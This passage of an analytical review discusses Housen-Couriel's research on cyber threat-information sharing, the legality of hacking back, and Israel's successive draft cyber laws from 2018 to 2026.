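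She applied this idea to privacy in a draft for a November 2020 colloquium at Indiana University, *Polycentric Regulatory Models for the Safeguarding of Personal Data Privacy and IP*. Most threat indicators contain no personal data, but some include email addresses, bank account numbers or victims' names. The GDPR lets an organisation process such data for a legitimate interest unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. In July 2020, in Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans adequately. Housen-Couriel concluded that the ruling put sharing platforms' use of personal data in doubt.

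She proposed three solutions and called all of them difficult. European regulators could declare that sharing information for cybersecurity is a task in the public interest. Legislatures could exempt approved platforms from liability, though every country involved would probably have to do so. Or engineers could build tools that find and remove personal data, though this might make the warnings less useful.

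Her reading of the ruling seems too broad in one respect. Schrems II was about data leaving the EU, so it has little bearing on a bank in Paris that warns a bank in Frankfurt. The GDPR's preamble also recognises network security as a legitimate interest. However, the ruling did create a problem for a global body like FS-ISAC. The EU approved a new arrangement with the United States in 2023, but transfers to many other countries still need separate safeguards.

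The polycentric part of the argument is less developed. Housen-Couriel suggests that a platform with more kinds of participants would have more people watching over privacy, but she presents this as a question for further research. More participants also create more places where data can leak, and she accepts that trust may become harder to build as a group grows. She describes FS-ISAC and the US government platform she studied as "relatively non polycentric", and FS-ISAC keeps central banks and regulators in a separate forum. She credits the Israeli centre's success partly to its small size. Her examples therefore support sharing among similar companies better than they support opening the group to everyone.

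### A bank finds malicious code

Suppose a bank in the EU that belongs to FS-ISAC finds malicious code on a server and learns that the attacker has copied some customer records. It has to decide quickly what to tell whom.

| Recipient | What the bank passes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Other banks | Threat indicators, the weakness the attacker used, defences that worked | Customer records, commercial information and, if it prefers, its own name |
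| Financial supervisor | Its identity, the timing, the effect on its services and on other countries | Customer details that the supervisor does not need |
| Data protection authority | The kind of data lost, roughly how many people it concerns, the likely consequences | Names of individual customers |
| National response team or police | Threat indicators and evidence of the crime | Personal data with no bearing on the attack |

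The bank has a choice only about the first recipient and, in part, the last. It must report a major incident to its supervisor under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, and must normally report the loss of personal data under the GDPR. It can warn other banks first, since a threat indicator is useful before anyone knows how much damage was done.

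Deciding what to share is hard when information is both personal and useful. The email address an attacker used to send the code may belong to an innocent person whose account the attacker took over, but other banks need it to block the same messages. Housen-Couriel quotes a paper, available from FS-ISAC, that divides personal data in threat reports into false identities, victims' data and the attackers' own data. According to the paper, removing all of it would be disproportionately onerous and would defeat the purpose of sharing. FS-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the categories are useful. The bank has a good case for sharing the attacker's address widely, but a much weaker one for sharing a stolen card number, which mainly concerns the bank that issued the card.

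### From companies to states

Housen-Couriel also studied whether states and international bodies were willing to share information, in *An Analytical Review and Comparison of Operative Measures Included in Cyber Diplomatic Initiatives*. Her study for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts and former officials, appeared in the commission's *Briefings from the Research Advisory Group* (2017) for a meeting in New Delhi that November, although her own list of publications dates it to 2018.

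She collected 84 initiatives from public sources, choosing any that contained binding or voluntary measures to improve international cybersecurity. They range from treaties and UN reports to company proposals and the Tallinn Manual 2.0. She identified 40 distinct measures, grouped them into 27 topics drawn from the documents, and counted how many initiatives contained each topic. General information sharing was the most common, appearing in 43 initiatives. Mechanisms for international cooperation appeared in 35, cooperation between governments and companies in 31, cooperation against cybercrime in 30, and a named contact point for exchanging information in 29. Only 18 included real-time information sharing around the clock.

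The count shows what governments and organisations are willing to put in writing. A treaty with 56 member states and a company's policy proposal each count as one initiative. Housen-Couriel warns that the same states may be repeating themselves in several documents, that she could not include many Asian initiatives, and that a rare measure may matter more than a common one. A hotline for dangerous incidents appears in only five initiatives, but could do more good than the promises to create a "culture of cybersecurity" that appear in 25. Researchers still know little about whether states keep their promises, according to interface's *Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*.

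Her *Cyber Peace* chapter uses these results in its argument. She adopts the legal scholar Scott Shackelford's definition of cyber peace as a network of rules and institutions that brings cyber threats down to the level of other business and security risks. Cyber peace in this sense does not require an end to all conflict. She argues that information sharing is essential to it, and that states can start now because they do not first have to agree on binding rules. Between states, sharing works as a confidence-building measure, a type of step that the Cold War powers used to reduce mistrust while they negotiated over arms. She thinks sharing might in time become part of the care that international law requires of states.

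A voluntary measure is easy to accept partly because it requires little. Support for sharing information drops from 43 initiatives to 18 when the sharing has to happen in real time, which suggests that support falls as the commitment becomes more useful and demanding.

She extended the subject to satellites in her paper for the International Astronautical Congress in Dubai in October 2021. The Federmann Cyber Security Center lists information sharing between companies and governments in outer space among her recent research interests. The *Cyber Peace* chapter, published in April 2022, proposes comparing cyber information sharing with efforts to remove debris from orbit, where each operator also depends on what the others do. Satellite companies have good reason to warn each other, because a weakness in common equipment can affect several networks at once. But many of them have military customers,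 so her decision to set aside military exchanges, which makes sense for banks, would leave out much of what happens in space.

### Does sharing work?

The clearest documented benefit of sharing is speed. Housen-Couriel cites research in which automated sharing among financial institutions cut the average time between producing a threat indicator and starting a response from about 10 hours to 4 minutes. Malicious code can spread through a company in under an hour, so this is a large gain, but it doesn't show how many attacks the faster warnings stopped. Her other example is a serious Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency reported to Microsoft in January 2020. The government's platform quickly distributed the warning and the fix, but Microsoft also released the fix to the public, so it is hard to say what the platform added.

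She acknowledges that participation is low. FS-ISAC depends on voluntary contributions, so a bank can read others' warnings without sharing any of its own. Some companies fear that a report will make them look vulnerable, or that a government will use their data for surveillance or immigration control. Staff also lose time on false alarms. One critic she cites counted 55 government-initiated partnerships in the United States alone, too many for most organisations to follow. In 2019 she had already identified significant challenges in making shared information relevant, timely and sufficiently detailed.

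Some of these problems appear to remain. In ENISA's *Blueprint Panel* (2026), a January report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, participants said that organisations still used different platforms and data formats and needed a common vocabulary for reporting incidents. ENISA added that exchanges between public bodies and companies were still lopsided. This counts against Housen-Couriel's expectation that standard formats and automation would draw in more organisations, at least as quickly as she hoped. However, ENISA found that partnership programmes help build trust, which she considers the main condition for sharing. These findings are based on practitioners' impressions, which are useful for identifying obstacles but don't measure how much protection sharing provides.

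### Hacking back

Sharing information about a cyberattack helps the next victim more than the first. A company that is losing data may want to enter the attacker's computers to stop the attack or destroy the stolen data. Housen-Couriel's 2021 chapter *Hacking Back under International Law: Toward Effective Remedies against Cyberattacks for Non-State Actors* addresses this practice, known as hacking back.

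Companies hit by a cyberattack have few good options. A company can defend its own network, go to the police, or sue, if it can find the attacker and a court with jurisdiction. If a foreign state was responsible, the company can ask its own government to take up the claim, but the government is free to refuse. Entering the attacker's system is usually a crime. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to prohibit intentional access to a computer without right, and has no general exception for victims. A company also cannot justify hacking back as a countermeasure, because only states may take countermeasures.

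Government authorisation would not remove the legal problem. If a state instructs or controls a private hacker, it is responsible for the hacker's conduct under international law and must justify it as a lawful countermeasure. If the company acts alone, its state is not normally responsible for the company's conduct, but may still be at fault if it knows that someone is using its territory to cause serious harm abroad and does not take feasible steps to stop it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 sets out this duty of due diligence in Rules 6 and 7, but several governments, including Israel's, have questioned whether the duty binds states in cyberspace.

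Critics of hacking back object that the victim may identify the wrong attacker, that it may break into computers the attacker hijacked from a hospital or another innocent party, and that a foreign government may mistake a private response for a state attack and retaliate. Housen-Couriel's other work is relevant to all three objections. In 2011 she called for better ways of tracing attacks. Her later study for the Global Commission found a mechanism for attribution in only 2 of the 84 initiatives, and Microsoft was the only organisation she credited with proposing one. A company that thinks it has found its attacker therefore has no generally accepted body to check its conclusion. Her scale of proportionate responses to attacks on satellites would limit escalation and harm to third parties, but she designed it for states.

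Information sharing largely avoids these difficulties. As Housen-Couriel points out, the threshold for issuing an alert is much the same whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an insider. A bank can warn other banks about malicious code without knowing who sent it.

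## Israel's cyber agency and the dispute over its powers

The Israeli government has tried for about a decade to pass a law that would let it make companies act on warnings about cyberattacks. Housen-Couriel helped plan the country's cyber institutions, described them for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and later wrote about two of the bills that would have widened the Israeli institutions' powers.

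### From an advisory bureau to the INCD

Israel began protecting its most important computer systems in 2002, as Housen-Couriel (2017) explains in *National Cyber Security Organisation*. A ministerial committee set up an agency inside the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to oversee the cybersecurity of bodies such as ministries, banks, power and water companies, hospitals, ports and the national airline. Most other companies handled their own cybersecurity.

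In November 2010 the prime minister launched the National Cyber Initiative, a task force of about eighty specialists from the military, ministries, universities and companies. Housen-Couriel co-chaired its committee on policy and regulation, so her report is partly an insider's account. After six months the task force made twelve recommendations, which the government incorporated into Resolution 3611 of August 2011. The resolution also created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office to advise the government and recommend policy, with no operational role.

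Two more resolutions followed in February 2015. Resolution 2443 left regulation to the existing ministries and authorities, each in its own field, so the Ministry of Transport would deal with cybersecurity in transport. Resolution 2444 created a second body, the National Cyber Security Authority, to run the day-to-day defence of civilian networks, including the national response team. It was also supposed to prepare a cyber law. The Bureau and the Authority together made up the Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD), and a resolution of December 2017 settled the structure of the merged organisation. (In an article of 2018 Housen-Couriel dates the directorate itself to 2011, but her report shows that only the Bureau existed then.)

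A government resolution does not give officials the power to enter a private company's network, so the INCD depended on companies' consent and on the sectoral regulators. Giving it more power was controversial even inside the security establishment. In a memo to the prime minister that leaked in 2017, the Mossad, the Shin Bet, the army and the Defence Ministry opposed expanding the agency's authority.

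### The 2018 bill

The government published its first full cyber bill in June 2018. *A Look at Israel's New Draft Cybersecurity Law*, which Housen-Couriel wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations during the public comment period, described a much stronger INCD. Under the bill, the agency could issue national guidance on cybersecurity even in fields with their own regulators, such as finance, health and energy. It would run a detection hub to give early warning of attacks, with what amounted to a national database of threat indicators and other data. It would not strike back at attackers, which would remain a task for the military and the security agencies.

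The INCD could also demand documents and computer data from companies to identify, prevent or limit an attack, and could seize equipment to inspect it. It would need court approval for some measures, such as intervening in a company's network, but the bill waived this under certain conditions if the head of the INCD thought the matter urgent.

Companies got something in return. Those that shared information with the INCD or with competitors would be immune from antitrust and other civil claims, which would remove one of the main legal obstacles to sharing. The bill also divided the information that the INCD collected or received into three classes with different safeguards:

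- data of "techno-security value", meaning indicators of an attack
- data that could not reasonably identify a person or organisation
- data that privacy law or other Israeli laws already protected

Housen-Couriel found "robust regulatory innovations" in the bill alongside controversial powers, and saw a difficult balance between national security and individual rights. She reported public doubts about the database and data safeguards, and thought the powers to enter networks and take equipment might not survive the legislative process. The waiver for urgent cases looks like the weakest part of the design, because the head of the agency that wanted to intervene would also decide whether there was time to ask a judge. The bill did not advance.

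### The 2021 bill and the case against it

In February 2021 the Prime Minister's Office published a shorter bill that would expire after two years. It would let the INCD carry out "computer protection actions" in a company's private network or instruct the company to do so. If the company did not cooperate, the INCD could ask a court for access to the company's servers. The company would pay the costs, the INCD would accept no liability, and the court could hear the request without the company present.

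In *Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2021), Housen-Couriel and two Hebrew University colleagues in international law, Tal Mimran and Yuval Shany, opposed the bill in this form. She was probably still chief legal officer of Konfidas, whose clients were the kind of companies the bill could affect, so she knew their concerns well but was not a neutral observer.

They argue first that compulsion was probably unnecessary because companies already cooperated. They had seen no strong indications that any company had refused to work with the INCD in a crisis, let alone one involving national security. The government said the risk of attack had risen because the pandemic had moved so much work online, and several Israeli companies had recently been hit. The higher risk is a reason to want better protection, but it doesn't show that companies were refusing help. However, a company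 and the INCD would both have reason to keep a refusal quiet, and an emergency power can be worth having even if officials hardly ever use it.

The better argument for compulsion concerns what companies do before an attack, because a company that cooperates fully once attackers are inside its network may still have neglected its defences for years. The government made this argument more fully five years later. According to the explanatory notes to its *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), the National Cyber Defence Bill, many organisations protect themselves inadequately because they do not take the risk seriously enough, even though an attack on one of them can hurt the wider public. Shwartz Altshuler also points out in the Times of Israel that large parts of the economy have no binding standard for cyber protection.

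They also object that state intervention would make companies complacent, since businesses that expect the government to rescue them may spend less on their own security. This is plausible, but the bill's terms weaken the objection. A company would have to pay for the rescue and let officials into its network, and it could not hold the INCD liable for any damage. Few managers would choose this over adequate defences. The objection also depends on companies having been careful when responsibility was theirs alone, which the government disputes.

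Housen-Couriel and her co-authors make a stronger argument about the sectoral regulators. Unlike the 2018 text, the 2021 bill did not address how the INCD should work with them. A bank or hospital could have received different instructions from its own regulator and from the INCD, with no rule on which to follow. The bill did allow government bodies to share the data they collected, which might have helped them coordinate. But she and her co-authors worried about leaks and could not tell whether foreign intelligence services might receive the data too.

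They also thought a two-year law was the wrong form for such a large change, and suspected that the government had chosen it to get the bill passed quickly and extend it later. They wanted a permanent law based on cooperation, with proper oversight. A temporary law does let parliament see how a power works before making it permanent. Israel later tried this on a smaller scale with a temporary law of 2023, which let the INCD give instructions to digital service and hosting companies during severe attacks. The Israeli government says the law markedly improved the country's cyber defence, but no independent evaluation supports that claim so far. The law was still in force in May 2026, well over two years later, so they had reason to be suspicious.

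One of their privacy concerns was smaller than they first thought. They originally wrote that Article 9 would let the INCD receive "the personal data and details of clients of private companies". A published correction changed this to the contact details of business clients, and according to the article, the power applied to clients who were themselves exposed to a severe attack. The INCD would need these details to warn them, and Housen-Couriel favours early warnings elsewhere. The correction does not affect the wider concern about what officials might see once inside a company's servers.

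### The 2026 bill

The government published a new draft on 22 January 2026. In *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection*, lawyers Ravia and Hammer (2026) counted it as the third attempt in recent years. The bill's English name varies because "protection" and "defence" translate the same Hebrew word. The government formally tabled a revised text on 27 May.

The new bill is mainly about prevention. It requires every organisation to take reasonable measures to protect itself, but has no special penalty for failing to do so. The detailed duties apply to "essential organisations", which include government bodies and larger organisations in fields such as communications, energy, water, health, transport and food supply. A communications provider, for example, generally qualifies if it has at least 200,000 subscribers. Essential organisations must meet a basic level of protection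 by following one of several recognised standards. The government left out the financial sector because that sector already has well-developed rules.

An essential organisation must also report significant attacks. It can report immediately and again once it has dealt with the attack, or send a first report within 24 hours, an update within 72 hours and a final report later. The same report goes to both the INCD and the sectoral regulator. The law firm Gornitzky, in *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026), puts the fine for most violations at 640,000 shekels, and company officers who fail to supervise compliance may have to pay fines themselves.

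When drafting the bill, the government considered giving all the powers to the INCD but kept the regulators in charge because they know their own industries. It did so even though it had found large differences in the money and skill they put into cybersecurity. Under the bill, each regulator has a cyber unit that follows the INCD's professional guidance. In March 2026, the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank where Shany has been a research fellow, called this model "managed decentralised". It considered the preparatory work thorough but saw difficulties in the draft.

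### A company refuses to let the INCD in

Suppose attackers break into a private electricity company with 150 megawatts of generating capacity, enough to make it an essential organisation under the 2026 bill. The older rules for critical state infrastructure do not apply to it. The INCD wants to work on the company's servers, but the company refuses because it fears the work could cause an outage and does not want officials to see its customers' data.

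| | 2018 bill | 2021 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steps in | The INCD | The INCD | Normally the energy regulator, and the INCD in certain cases |
| What officials can do | Demand data, seize equipment, intervene in the network | Get access to the servers or tell the company what to do | Give binding instructions, which the company carries out itself |
| Role of the court | Must approve intervention in the network, unless the head of the INCD invokes urgency | Must approve access, but may decide without hearing the company | Section 14 requires no court approval for instructions |

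In 2018 the company's refusal might have achieved little, because the INCD could have intervened in an urgent case without a judge's approval. In 2021 a judge would have had to approve any intervention, but the company might not have been able to explain its fear of an outage before the decision.

The 2026 bill has a longer procedure. A senior official at the regulator first decides that the attack is severe, after consulting the INCD if possible. The regulator then tells the company why and gives it a reasonable time to deal with the attack itself. If the company's response is inadequate, the regulator can issue binding instructions after giving the company a chance to put its case. These may require the company to scan its systems, remove malicious code, disconnect a computer or install security software that works only inside its network. The official must consider cost, privacy and the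 risk to the company's operations, and must choose the less harmful way of dealing with the attack.

According to the explanatory notes, officials may not operate the company's computers even at this stage, so the company could keep officials off its servers. But it might have to give them a copy of the data on those servers, which would defeat part of the purpose of refusing access. If it ignored the instructions, it would risk fines. Officials could also enter its premises, but Gornitzky describes this as a power to check compliance with the protection and reporting rules, not to take over the response to an attack.

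The INCD could take over from the regulator if the regulator asked for help, or if the head of the INCD found a real risk that the attack would spread quickly to many organisations, reach another sector, or harm national security or public safety. An attack on an electricity company could easily meet one of these conditions. After taking over, the INCD would have exactly the same powers as the regulator.

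These powers to give instructions would not apply to a furniture maker, for example, if it was neither an essential organisation nor a digital service or hosting provider. The 2018 and 2021 bills, by contrast, covered private companies much more generally.

### Which objections the new text meets

Housen-Couriel has published no known assessment of the 2026 bill. The bill almost completely meets two of the 2021 objections, because it is permanent and states who is in charge when the INCD and a sectoral regulator are both involved. It also largely addresses the fear of complacency, because companies remain responsible for their own defence and face fines if they neglect it.

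The bill only partly addresses concerns about intrusion and privacy. It stops officials from operating a company's systems themselves, which is a large improvement on 2021. According to Gornitzky, officials must also generally delete personal data within two years. However, a regulator can issue instructions without asking a judge first. The company could presumably challenge them in court afterwards, but during an attack it would probably have to comply before the court ruled.

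Under a separate power, the head of the INCD can order essential organisations to deal with an urgent risk before any attack has happened, if the prime minister approves. The organisations have 48 hours to object, but the objection goes to a senior manager at the INCD and does not normally suspend the order. The INCD would review its own decisions, at least at first, which fits poorly with the independent oversight that Housen-Couriel, Mimran and Shany wanted.

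The new bill contradicts their view that compulsion is unnecessary. An audit by the State Comptroller, which The Jerusalem Post summarised in *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security* in June 2026, contains evidence for both sides. Before the war that began in October 2023, the INCD had warned that protection was insufficient in parts of the economy, which suggests that voluntary cooperation had not been enough. Yet from the start of the war until June 2025, no cyber incident significantly harmed the Israeli economy, although hundreds could have done serious damage. Cooperation may have helped prevent such harm, but so may the temporary law of 2023, the strong protection of critical infrastructure, or luck.

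The Comptroller also found that from 2020 to June 2025 the INCD did not submit the twice-yearly reports on the protection of computer systems that it was required to give the prime minister and other senior officials. This strengthens the case for close outside supervision if the INCD gains more power. Ynetnews reported in *Government indifference, exposed databases* that the INCD replied that the new law would improve protection and strengthen the ministries as regulators. The reply addresses the criticism of weak protection but not the missing reports.

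### Still waiting for a final vote

The 2026 bill passed the first of three readings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on 8 June, during the war with Iran. i24NEWS's *Israel adopts a cybersecurity law in its first reading* (2026) calls the vote unanimous, and The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran* reports no votes against. The head of the INCD, Yossi Karadi, called it a historic milestone and said other advanced countries had passed similar laws about ten years earlier. The bill then went to the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, which can still change it before the second and third readings.

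The committee had little time, because the Knesset dissolved on 17 July and was not due to meet again before the election of 27 October, according to Naharnet's *Israel parliament dissolves as it gears up for elections* (2026). There is no sign that the bill passed its remaining readings before then, or that the new Knesset has taken it up. Even before the June vote, The Jerusalem Post thought it unlikely to become law before 2027. Israeli law allows a new Knesset to resume work on a bill that has passed its first reading, as this one has, if the government asks it to.
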